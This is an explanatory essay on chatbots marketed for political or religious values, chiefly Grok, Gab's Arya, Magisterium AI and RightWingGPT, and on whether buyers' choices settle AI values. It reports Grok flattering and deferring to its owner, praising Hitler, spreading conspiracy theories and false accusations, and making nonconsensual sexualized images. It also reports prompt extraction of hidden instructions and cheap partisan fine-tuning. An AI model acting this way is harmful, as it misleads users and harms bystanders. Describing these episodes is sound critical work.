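# Chatbots Sold on Their Values: What the Market Shows About Who Decides the Values of AI

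## How a chatbot gets its values, and the case for letting buyers choose them

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. People use chatbots for recipes, letters and computer code, but they also ask about subjects on which citizens disagree, such as abortion, taxes or the existence of God. The chatbot's answers depend partly on decisions made by the company that sells it. Most companies say little about those decisions in their advertising, but a few market their chatbots as conservative, Christian, Catholic or "anti-woke". These products raise the question of whether the public can settle which values AI models hold simply by choosing among chatbots.

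The answers can differ a good deal. In 2025 researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and reported the results in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They asked each chatbot to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini gave no rating even after repeated prompting, and its standard reply was that an AI has no political beliefs. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Nearly all the others either rated both parties at 50 or gave no number. The answers can also differ along religious lines. *I Asked Catholic AI Bots a Few Questions*, published on Catholic365, compares answers to "What is a human?" from Magisterium AI, which draws on Catholic documents, and Microsoft's Copilot. Magisterium AI began by describing a person made in the image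 of God, while Copilot began by describing a mammal with advanced cognitive abilities.

Arya and Magisterium AI are value-branded chatbots, meaning their sellers give a political, moral or religious stance as a reason to choose them. A stance is the position an answer takes on a contested question. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that Gab describes Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Magisterium AI's website calls it the leading "answer engine for the Catholic Church", a slogan that Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* disputes. Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose assistants, which their makers sell mainly on usefulness. Schaul found clear leanings in several general-purpose assistants, but their makers do not offer those leanings as a reason to buy.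 Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have instead published studies that present their models as unbiased.

### Four places where a seller can set a stance

A company can shape a chatbot's answers through training data, post-training, the system prompt and retrieval. Training data and post-training change the model itself. The system prompt and retrieval change only the text the model receives along with the user's question.

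A chatbot's values come first from its training data. Every chatbot is built on a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the internet. Views that are common in that text become likely answers. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist interviewed for The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*, said this tilts chatbots toward today's prevailing culture, since far fewer digital documents survive from earlier decades. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that the data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people. A seller can add or remove text to correct for this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the "anti-woke" chatbot Grok, has vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to Michigan Public's *Elon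 Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Changing the training data is the most expensive way to intervene, because new text has no effect until someone trains a model on it. Most small firms can't train a large base model from scratch, so they start with another company's model and whatever it has already learned. The effect of the data also lasts. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok may still lean left because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs. This is conjecture, but plausible. Users can see almost none of the training data. In Stanford Law School's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to tell like it is*, the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily said the public has "zero visibility" into how companies build these models.

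In post-training, the company trains the base model further on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own attempts. The ratings may come from paid workers or from an automated process that applies a written list of principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how Anthropic trained an earlier Claude with such a process, rewarding outputs that fitted the list and penalizing those that departed from it. Post-training can introduce a slant that nobody intended. Daniel Gross, quoted in Stratechery's *Aggregator’s AI Risk*, argued that a model is especially sensitive to the last examples it sees, and that a few words in the instructions to human raters can bias their ratings, after which the errors compound. He thought the early ChatGPT acquired its liberal leanings this way.

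Post-training can be very cheap for a seller who starts from someone else's model. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, puts the total cost of two experimental chatbots with opposite politics, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, at about $2,000. A large laboratory's full post-training costs far more, since it also has to teach the model to be useful. Post-training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, and the change lasts until somebody trains the model again. The effect on the model's answers may not be consistent, however. Brookings attributes Arya's conservative answers to this kind of training, yet when the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers varied on 42.5 percent of them. According to *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, AI laboratories now write a "constitution" or model specification that states the values they intend. If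 a laboratory publishes this document, users can read what the company was aiming for, but only tests of the model's answers can show whether the training achieved it.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the seller gives the model before the user's first message. An employee can change it at almost no cost by editing the text. The change takes effect at once and can be undone just as fast. Over one holiday weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to PolitiFact. But models told how to behave "don't always listen", Roose writes in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, because a few paragraphs of instruction have to work against everything the model learned in training.

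Whether users can read the system prompt depends on the seller. xAI had made Grok's instructions public, so journalists could report the edit. Google had not made Gemini's public in early 2024. Stratechery reproduces a passage that a Twitter user claimed to have extracted from Gemini. The passage told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities in pictures of people and not to reveal the guidelines.

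With retrieval, software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which answers from them. Magisterium AI works this way. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* put the product's library at more than 5,700 documents of official church teaching and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, while Brasch's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* gives 27,000 documents. The seller pays to gather and digitise the texts but doesn't have to train anything, and can replace the library at any time.

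It is less certain how much a chatbot's sources determine its views. The traditionalist Catholic site OnePeterFive asked four chatbots that describe themselves as Catholic and answer from fixed sets of sources whether a person has a natural right to choose and spread any religion, free from government interference. Three answers affirmed the right. The fourth, from a chatbot called Master Catechism, began with "No". OnePeterFive's *Pop Quiz! Which One Is Catholic?* attributes the split to the documents. That may be correct, but the site asked only one question and did not look at the system prompts, which could produce the same split. Partisan sources evidently do not guarantee partisan answers. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning, but still landed on the liberal side of the Political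 Compass, a quiz that scores economic and social views.

Retrieval is the easiest of the four for a user to check. Our Sunday Visitor reported that at a public demonstration, Magisterium AI's answer about Islam came with links to six church documents that anyone could open. But users cannot see from the links which documents the system passed over, and Religion News Service has complained that Magisterium AI favours some documents and ignores others.

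### The market argument

Some of these changes are cheap enough for a small company to make. That fact supports an argument for leaving the values of AI to buyers, which runs in four steps:

1. People disagree about values, so no single set of answers will satisfy everyone.
2. Sellers can build chatbots with different values, and will do so where they see customers.
3. Each person can pick the chatbot whose values he or she prefers, and leave it for another.
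4. Therefore no central body, whether a government, a panel of experts or one dominant company, needs to decide which values AI should have.

When Anthropic built a constitution from statements collected from the public, the result shared only about half of its concepts and values with the company's own. Stratechery argues that this kind of disagreement matters more for chatbots than for search engines. People of all persuasions can find what they want among a search engine's many results, but a chatbot gives one answer, so people who object to its morals have a strong reason to use a different chatbot.

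David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the clearest case for letting buyers choose. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024), he asks who decides which values count as "human values" when companies promise to align AI with them. He argues that companies should be free to build in whatever views they like, because a dissatisfied user is "mere clicks away" from a rival. People who leave a social network lose their audience there, he says, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends all use a different one. He expects biased or restrictive products to create demand for alternatives, and he regards regulation as the main threat because it could keep those alternatives from reaching the market. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law article, also argues that competition among chatbots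 and other sources of information can achieve much of what people expect from regulators. In PJ Media's *The Rise of Woke AI* (2026), a conservative columnist advises buyers to weigh a chatbot's politics as they would a friend's.

Different values need not come from different companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that ChatGPT's default should be as neutral as possible and that personalization would do the rest, Schaul notes. Stratechery imagines Google publishing a whole collection of system prompts and matching one to each user. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* would have every leading laboratory build many AIs on many constitutions. (A chatbot can also drift toward the view it believes a user holds, without the user having chosen anything; this is accommodation, and the audits of rival chatbots take it up.)

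*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can help a user even when no seller wants exactly what the user wants. The model represents each party's goals as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. It assumes that the user's function lies close to the convex hull of the sellers' functions, which means that some weighted average of them, with no negative weights, comes near to the user's. Suppose a user wants only accuracy, *a*, while one seller wants accuracy plus a push to the left, *a + s*, and another wants accuracy plus an equal push to the right, *a − s*. The plain average of the sellers' functions is *a*, so the assumption holds although both sellers are biased. If both push left, every weighted average does too, and the assumption fails. When it holds, a user who deals strategically with several such AI models can do as well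 as with one perfectly aligned model.

This mechanism differs from the one in the four steps because the user gains by playing sellers off against each other, and does not need to find one that shares his or her values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different goals, and distinguishes sellers that can offer each user a different model from sellers that must offer everyone the same one. Both papers show in theory what follows if sellers' aims differ in the required way, but evidence is needed to determine whether real sellers' aims do.

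Some people want the values of AI to be decided centrally. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, for example, outlines a council that would adopt one or more constitutions for AI models. The law would not require laboratories to train on these constitutions, but a laboratory that declined would give up the federal contracts that required it. People who favor letting buyers choose a chatbot's values argue that no such council is needed.

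### Two meanings of "settle"

The claim that buyers settle the values of AI can be a causal one, meaning that their choices determine which values the models have. On this reading, companies make more conservative chatbots if they sell, and change or drop them if nobody wants them. Sales figures, tests of chatbots' answers and studies of why people choose a product are all evidence for or against this claim.

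It can also mean that buyers' choices justify the values. The modest version of this claim is that the values become legitimate because people freely accepted them. The bolder version is that the values the market favours are the right ones, or at least better than those a committee would pick. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* makes a claim of the modest kind when it lists greater political legitimacy among the benefits of having many constitutions.

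The two meanings are easy to separate. If most people bought whichever chatbot flattered them most, their purchases would determine how chatbots behave, but a critic could still deny that this made flattery a good value for an AI. Inserra moves from one meaning to the other when he asks who has the authority to decide what a human value is, then points to the freedom to switch products. The later discussion of objections covers whether that freedom can settle the question of authority.

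### Five conditions

On either meaning, a market can settle the values of AI only if certain things are true of it.

1. The products differ. If every chatbot takes much the same stance whatever its label, a buyer who switches changes the brand and keeps the values.
2. Buyers can see how they differ. People who cannot tell what stance a chatbot takes, or who have only the advertising to go on, may pay for values they do not get.
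3. Buyers choose on that ground. If they pick a chatbot for its price, its skill at writing code or its place on their phone, then sales carry little information about values.
4. New sellers can enter. People whose views no existing company serves have nothing to choose unless someone can afford to build it for them.
5. The costs fall on those who choose. When a chatbot's answers harm people who never picked it, the buyer's consent cannot stand in for theirs.

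## Grok: the chatbot sold as anti-woke

More is public about Grok than about most chatbots. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which help show who decides its values. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, disclosed user numbers and financial accounts in 2026 to sell its shares on the stock market. These disclosures show roughly how many people use and pay for Grok, but are weak evidence of their reasons.

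### From TruthGPT to "truth-seeking"

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a rival called TruthGPT, which he described as a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand ..." (Fortune, 2023). He complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, "which is another way of saying untruthful things" (SFist, 2023). He also argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, and said that this "might be the best path to safety" (Inquirer Technology, *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI*, 2023). The experts Zahn consulted for *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (2023) questioned whether Musk himself was neutral.

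Musk promised that Grok would be accurate and that it would not lean left. These promises conflict whenever the accurate answer is the progressive one. Somebody then has to decide which promise to keep, and much of Grok's later history consists of such decisions. A promise of truth is also harder for customers to hold a company to than a promise of conservative answers, because the company can describe almost any change of stance as the correction of an error.

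xAI announced the product, now called Grok, on 4 November 2023 and offered it first to paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network. The company's launch text, which TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X’s AI Tool Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ Rival to ChatGPT* reproduces, promised "a rebellious streak", live knowledge of the world through X, and answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". That was a promise of humor and fewer refusals, and it did not mention left or right. The political label came mostly from Musk. He called Grok "based", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’ AI Chatbot Grok*, which is internet slang for being unapologetic about unfashionable opinions and is popular on the right. He said that Grok, unlike its competitors, was not "woke", and had told OpenAI's Sam Altman that "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie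 – is deadly". He also shared a screenshot in which Grok explained how to make cocaine, adding that the information was already on the web.

By 2026 xAI's owner was describing the product in more sober terms. SpaceX bought xAI that February and in May filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must give regulators and investors before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, an amended version from June, calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI model" and defines truth seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". It says live access to X gives Grok "diverse viewpoints" and so lets it deliver "the most objective and relevant insights". This description was written for investors, so it may not match what customers hear. Musk has kept up the political pitch elsewhere. In October 2025 he launched Grokipedia, an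 encyclopedia written by Grok, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers woke.

SpaceX's claim that X makes Grok more truthful is open to doubt, because a live feed supplies rumors as quickly as news. In April 2024, when many verified X users were spreading a false story that Iran had attacked Israel, Grok turned it into a news headline, nine days before Iran did attack. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported that Grok often amplified pro-Kremlin narratives and cited posts by journalists from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The institute found that ChatGPT also used many Russian state-attributed sources, so the weakness isn't unique to Grok.

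### The first complaints

When xAI opened Grok to subscribers of X's most expensive tier, Premium+, in December 2023, users soon noticed that it gave progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender identity. Subscribers who wanted an alternative to ChatGPT's politics had not got one. David Rozado, a research scientist, gave Grok the Political Compass quiz and placed it on the libertarian left, slightly further from the center than ChatGPT. Musk answered that xAI would take "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Neutrality is a more modest goal than the conservatism Gab advertises for Arya, and it requires a different correction.

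Grok's leftward lean may come partly from how xAI built the model. Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI, which had set out to replace ChatGPT's values, had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's GPT models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model can pick up the old one's habits along with its skills. The Decoder had already suggested something like this as a cause of the lean, and Musk's admission makes that more credible. It doesn't prove it, because distillation can be limited to subjects such as mathematics or code, and Musk's admission doesn't establish that the training material included political answers. Distillation saves a new seller a great deal of money, but the seller may have to spend some of it on removing unwanted habits from the new model.

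Some early edits had little to do with customers. In August 2024 Grok was wrongly telling people that the Democrats could not replace Joe Biden as their presidential candidate because the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Several secretaries of state, who oversee elections in most American states, asked for a correction, and Grok began sending people with election questions to a government website.

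In February 2025 users discovered that the system prompt of the new Grok 3 included an instruction to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line on their own initiative and that the company's code review had missed it. No customer is known to have asked for this instruction, which shielded xAI's owner and the president from criticism. If Babuschkin's account is right, Musk did not ask for it either, and a single employee could change Grok's answers for all its users. xAI also rewrote the prompt after Grok 3 named Musk or Trump when people asked which living American it would execute.

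### May 2025: "white genocide"

In the spring of 2025, Grok fact-checked a post by Musk about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, and concluded that no trustworthy sources supported the claim. About a month later, for a few hours in May, Grok brought up white genocide in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about something else.

xAI said the cause was an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and fixed it the same day. Several journalists pointed to Musk's past statements on the subject. The timing makes that suspicion natural, but nobody has shown that he ordered the change. Grok itself told *Guardian* staff that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot composes explanations of its own behavior in the same way as it composes everything else. Musk made a similar point that August, after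 X briefly suspended Grok's account and Grok gave users a political reason for it. "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended," he said. David Harris, who lectures on AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that either deliberate bias-setting inside the company or "data poisoning" by outsiders could be responsible. xAI's own statement favors an inside job.

Customers did not want these answers, which got in the way of whatever they had asked. The public embarrassment brought them one lasting benefit, because xAI promised more transparency and began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also added "truth-seeking and neutrality" to the beliefs the prompt set out for Grok. But within days Grok was expressing doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and the French government announced an investigation.

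### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

The best documented case of a user influencing Grok's politics began in June 2025, when someone complained on X that its answers were too progressive. Musk agreed, saying Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The published prompt now included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as well as the line about media bias that PolitiFact reported.

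Four days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. It called itself "MechaHitler", a name from an old video game, and treated a Jewish surname as grounds for suspicion. X deleted many of the posts, and by that evening Grok had stopped replying in text. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and apologized for the "horrific behavior".

According to xAI, a code update had restored older instructions that told Grok to be "maximally based", not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to mirror the tone, context and language of the X users it was answering. Some of those users were posting extremist material, and Grok copied them. The explanation is believable, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and it's hard to say how much the restored instructions contributed and how much the new "politically incorrect" line did. If xAI is right, the episode also shows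 a limit of published prompts, because a customer who had read that line on GitHub could not have predicted from it alone the damage caused by a change in the code around the chatbot.

The retreat was short. On 11 July xAI told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July it put the "politically incorrect" line back, according to a reconstruction *The New York Times* published in September.

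Much of the outside pressure during that week came from governments. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok over insults to the country's president, and Poland's digital minister asked the European Union to investigate after Grok produced obscene posts about the Polish prime minister. The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, canceled a contract that would have given its own employees access to Grok. This fits the market argument, because a buyer canceled over what a chatbot had said. But the buyer was a public agency, and federal agencies have since gained access to Grok under a separate agreement.

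### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, one day after the Hitler posts. Within a week users noticed something odd in the working notes the model displays before it answers. When they asked about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, or about abortion, Grok often searched X for Musk's opinions first. In one case the notes gave as a reason that "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence". It isn't clear whether anyone at xAI intended this. A model might learn from its training text that Musk owns the company and treat his views as a guide to what it ought to say. For the buyer the source of the habit hardly matters. People who chose Grok because they distrusted the established media were, on some questions, getting an answer that started from one man's posts.

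In November 2025, Grok's deference to Musk extended to telling users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick a model, and many of the answers disappeared. By then users were certainly encouraging Grok with increasingly absurd comparisons. But some of them reported that the flattery had first appeared in reply to unrelated questions, which adversarial prompting doesn't explain.

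### Whose preferences the edits followed

In September 2025 *The New York Times* compared thousands of Grok's responses from before and after the edits and concluded that xAI had made Grok more conservative on many issues. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok at first replied that it couldn't say without more data. After the July update, it named the left. Its answer on the greatest threat to Western civilization changed from misinformation and the polarization it causes to demographic collapse, a frequent concern of Musk's. A later version also responded that the "woke mind virus", a phrase Musk uses, posed "significant risks".

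The newspaper noted that many of the new answers matched Musk's personal views and that several of the changes came shortly after he had publicly disagreed with Grok. Timing of this kind falls short of proof that he gave an order each time, but it is hard to put down to chance. (Whether the edits moved Grok to the right of its rivals is a question for the audits, which come later.)

A defender of the market could reply that this is how branding should work. Grok's customers know who Musk is, and many presumably share his complaints about ChatGPT. When Grok gives a progressive answer, they aren't getting what they were promised, so an owner who steps in is serving his customers. The June 2025 complaint fits this account quite well, and so does the promise of neutrality after Rozado's test.

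Other edits don't fit the market argument well. Customers didn't buy Grok so that it would ignore reports about its owner or bring up South African farmers in unrelated conversations. Even in June 2025, the user's complaint led to a change because Musk agreed with it. People who objected from the other side in July got a change that lasted a week. The market argument also depends on customers leaving or threatening to leave, but the recorded triggers for Grok's edits are posts, press reports and official requests. Subscribers on either side may have left over Grok's politics, but SpaceX has published nothing that would show it.

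Other shareholders have little say either. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4 percent, so they can't outvote him. Customers could still force him to change course if enough of them stopped paying.

### How many people use Grok and pay for it

SpaceX estimates that about 550 million people used X or Grok at least once in the 30 days to 31 March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier. That is about 21 percent of the two services' combined users. Social Media Today treats it as the share of X's users who use Grok, but the 550 million also includes people who use only Grok. SpaceX identifies Grok's users by the source of their requests to its servers, so a person who once asked Grok to explain a post would seem to count the same as someone who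 works with it all day.

Far fewer people pay. About 1.9 million subscribe to one of the three SuperGrok plans, equal to 1.6 percent of the 117 million. Another 4.4 million pay for X Premium or Premium+, which include Grok among other benefits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports 6.3 million paid Grok subscribers, the sum of the two groups. That total overstates demand for Grok, since some people pay for X Premium because they want X. The 1.9 million figure is probably too low, because others pay for Premium to get Grok.

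The financial figures are even less clear. SpaceX's AI segment, which contains Grok, X and the company's data centers, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX recast its accounts to cover X for the whole year, so the revenue includes X's advertising. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that without the advertising the segment brought in 6.7 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $1.25 billion. That sum still includes payments for both X and Grok. SpaceX reports subscriptions to the two together, and Social Media Today puts their combined growth in 2025 at $365 million.

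The loss means that customers were not covering the cost of the product. It doesn't show that the public has rejected Grok, because SpaceX was building enormous data centers at the time and investing ahead of sales. An owner who can carry a loss of that size doesn't need his customers to approve of Grok's politics from month to month.

Later results are no easier to interpret. The segment's revenue was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone used to make in a quarter before it became X, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, up 247 percent from a year earlier, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). These were the latest quarterly results available at the beginning of October 2026.

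The AI division also sells cloud infrastructure, as ICT Business' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe* reports, so the jump may not reflect a rush of new Grok customers. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month over three years. A full quarter's rent would be $3.75 billion, more than the whole division took in, so the second-quarter figure can include at most part of it. Part of the rent would be enough to explain most of the $1.7 billion rise since the first quarter.

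The deal makes it harder to read Grok's accounts as a vote on its values. xAI built the data centers to train and run Grok. Investors call whatever protects a business from competitors its moat. "If Grok were the moat," Morningstar observes, Anthropic would be the last company to rent the servers that train it. Companies that buy Claude for its own qualities are now indirectly helping to pay for Grok.

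### What else comes with Grok

Even if the accounts separated Grok from X, they would not show how many people want an anti-woke chatbot, because xAI has never sold Grok's politics on their own.

X is the most important part of the package. Grok is built into the network, where hundreds of millions of people come across it without having looked for a chatbot. xAI has offered it free to X's users, within limits, since December 2024. Musk's companies have also put Grok in Tesla cars, where asking it for directions doesn't mean a driver endorses its values.

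Grok also has looser limits on content. When it first produced images, in August 2024, a reporter for *The Verge* got it to draw named politicians, copyrighted cartoon characters, terrorism and drug use. In July 2025 xAI added Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for nudity and sexual content, and a set of animated companions that includes a sexualized anime character called Ani. Some people who like these features may also like Grok's politics, and "anti-woke" can describe both, but they are separate reasons to subscribe. A religious conservative might want a chatbot to refuse more than a libertarian or a progressive would.

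xAI also competes on price and skill, as any general-purpose assistant does. It trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, largely on software-engineering tasks in the later stage of training, and Musk advertised it as about as good as Anthropic's Opus models, but faster and cheaper. SpaceX tells investors that the long-term economics of AI will depend on who can deliver computing at the lowest cost. A programmer who picks Grok on these grounds may never ask it a political question.

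One way around the problem would be to check whether subscriptions rose or fell just after a political edit. SpaceX hasn't published the figures this would require, and the comparison would be unreliable anyway because other changes happened at about the same time. The edits of July 2025 came in the same fortnight as the Hitler posts and the release of a much stronger model and the companions. In February 2025, hours after xAI announced Grok 3, X raised the price of Premium+ from $22 to $40 a month. Any change in sales after such events could have several causes. Surveys that ask people why they use a chatbot are better suited to the question, and a later section covers them.

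### People who never chose Grok

xAI sells users on Grok's irreverence, but SpaceX's prospectus lists it among the risk factors, where a company must tell investors what could go wrong. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a warning about features that produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", including the Spicy mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX says the results could include explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". SpaceX also concedes that AI outputs may "reflect unwanted forms of bias" and that it has few customers for its AI products compared with some competitors.

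In December 2025, people on X reported that Grok would alter photographs of real people, without their consent, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Users only had to type a request such as "put her in a bikini". Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Several countries opened criminal investigations or blocked access to Grok. In its prospectus, SpaceX mentions the allegations and warns of "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported. Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that the company has set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, in part because of complaints about sexualized images. In August 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that xAI had trained Grok on images of her being abused as a small child.

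This follows from xAI's promise of fewer refusals, which it has sold alongside conservative politics since the launch, and not from the politics themselves. The person who asked for the picture got what he wanted, so in a market he counts as a satisfied customer. The woman in the picture may never have used Grok, and switching to Claude would not help her. The number of people using Grok's features rose by 28 million in the first three months of 2026, while the scandal was in the news. The image tools may have attracted some of them, or the growth may have been unrelated, but the outcry evidently did not drive away more users than Grok gained.

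Grok's text has hurt bystanders too. During the July 2025 episode, users got Grok to write detailed fantasies of breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and raping him. That September, Grok falsely named a Canadian man as the killer of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim from an X account posing as a television station. The man deleted his social media account after strangers harassed him. Neither he nor Stancil had a subscription to cancel, and both said they were considering going to court.

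## Gab's Arya, Truth Search AI and other small conservative chatbots

xAI trains its own models and has an owner who can absorb billions of dollars in losses. Small sellers of conservative chatbots usually have neither advantage. They build on another company's model, and in some cases that company can cut them off.

### RightWingGPT: a change of politics for $300

In early 2023 David Rozado, who later tested Grok, gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes. Fourteen placed it on the left and one in the center. He then built a model to have roughly the opposite leanings and half-jokingly named it RightWingGPT. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his list, which shows that he wanted the model to be socially conservative and patriotic, to favor low taxes, free markets and military intervention abroad, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

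Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to the one behind ChatGPT. Fine-tuning is a small-scale form of post-training in which the developer supplies pairs of prompts and desired answers. Rozado gathered 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political quizzes. He added longer answers to open questions, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. His first account, quoted in a forum thread called *The Crazy Years*, puts the number of these longer answers at 489, but *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, puts it at 224. He then had another OpenAI model reword the material, which brought the total to 5,282 pairs.

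He did all this through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programmers use a model on the company's computers without getting a copy of it. The computing for all the trials, the training and the tests cost less than $300 in total.

RightWingGPT consistently scored right of center on quizzes that Rozado had kept out of the training data, and the people he invited to a private demonstration agreed that it leaned right. However, the brief compares RightWingGPT with ChatGPT and not with Davinci before the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how far the 5,282 pairs moved the model. The shift may have been smaller than the comparison suggests. When Rozado (2024) tested 24 chatbots, he found that base models lacked the left lean of the finished products, although their answers were too incoherent for him to be sure. A seller who starts from a finished assistant may therefore have to move the model further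 to make it lean right.

The $300 also leaves out Rozado's labor and the cost of hosting RightWingGPT for the public. He could not afford to host it, so he never released it. A company pays for a round of fine-tuning once, but its hosting bill grows with every question users ask.

Rozado and others have repeated the exercise with different material. Mowshowitz notes that Rozado's later pair of models used *National Review* on the right and *The New Yorker* on the left. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes models tuned to the right with posts from Truth Social and to the left with political discussions from Reddit. For *See How Easily A.I. Chatbots Can Be Taught to Spew Disinformation* (2024), *The New York Times* fine-tuned a free model from the French company Mistral on posts from Parler, a right-wing social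 network. Anyone may modify Mistral's free models, so the newspaper didn't have to ask permission.

Rozado's experiment with RightWingGPT supports the claim that rival chatbots are cheap to build, but he meant it as a warning against companies building them. He expected openly partisan chatbots to attract people who want their opinions confirmed and to send everyone else to chatbots friendlier to their own side, which would polarize society further. He wanted AI systems to stay neutral on questions that evidence cannot settle, such as abortion or the death penalty, and to offer people a range of sources.

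### Gab AI and Arya

Andrew Torba, who co-founded the social network Gab in 2016 and runs it, wanted to build a conservative chatbot. *The CEO Trying to Build a White, Christian, Secessionist Tech Industry*, a 2021 profile in The New Republic, describes his plan for a separate economy of technology companies beyond Silicon Valley's control. When Gab launched its chatbots in January 2024, he argued that every chatbot carries the bias of its creators, who in his view are mostly leftists at large companies. He also said those companies' worries about safety had made their products useless. An analysis in The Jerusalem Post by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, quotes a harsher version of his aim, to counter the "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" of mainstream AI.

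Gab AI consisted of a default chatbot, Arya, and a list of characters. A month after the launch, *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* counted 91 characters, including Donald Trump, the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski and Adolf Hitler. Gab labeled some of them as parodies, but not Trump or Hitler. The Hitler character called the Holocaust a propaganda campaign against the German people. There were also left-wing characters. Far-Left Helen placed Torba in a "far-right extremist movement", and Dakota, a trans rights activist, called his views reprehensible. The characters probably shared one model and differed in their instructions, since a small company is unlikely to have trained 91 models in a month.

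Gilbert's WIRED report also lists the instructions that Arya gave in response to a prompt designed to reveal them. The instructions were to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged, to oppose vaccines, and to treat the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration, as real. Chatbots can misreport their own instructions, but Arya's answers were consistent with these. It said that Trump had won in 2020 and that climate change was a scam. A buyer who wants conservative views on taxes or abortion may not want any of this, but Gab put it all in the same product.

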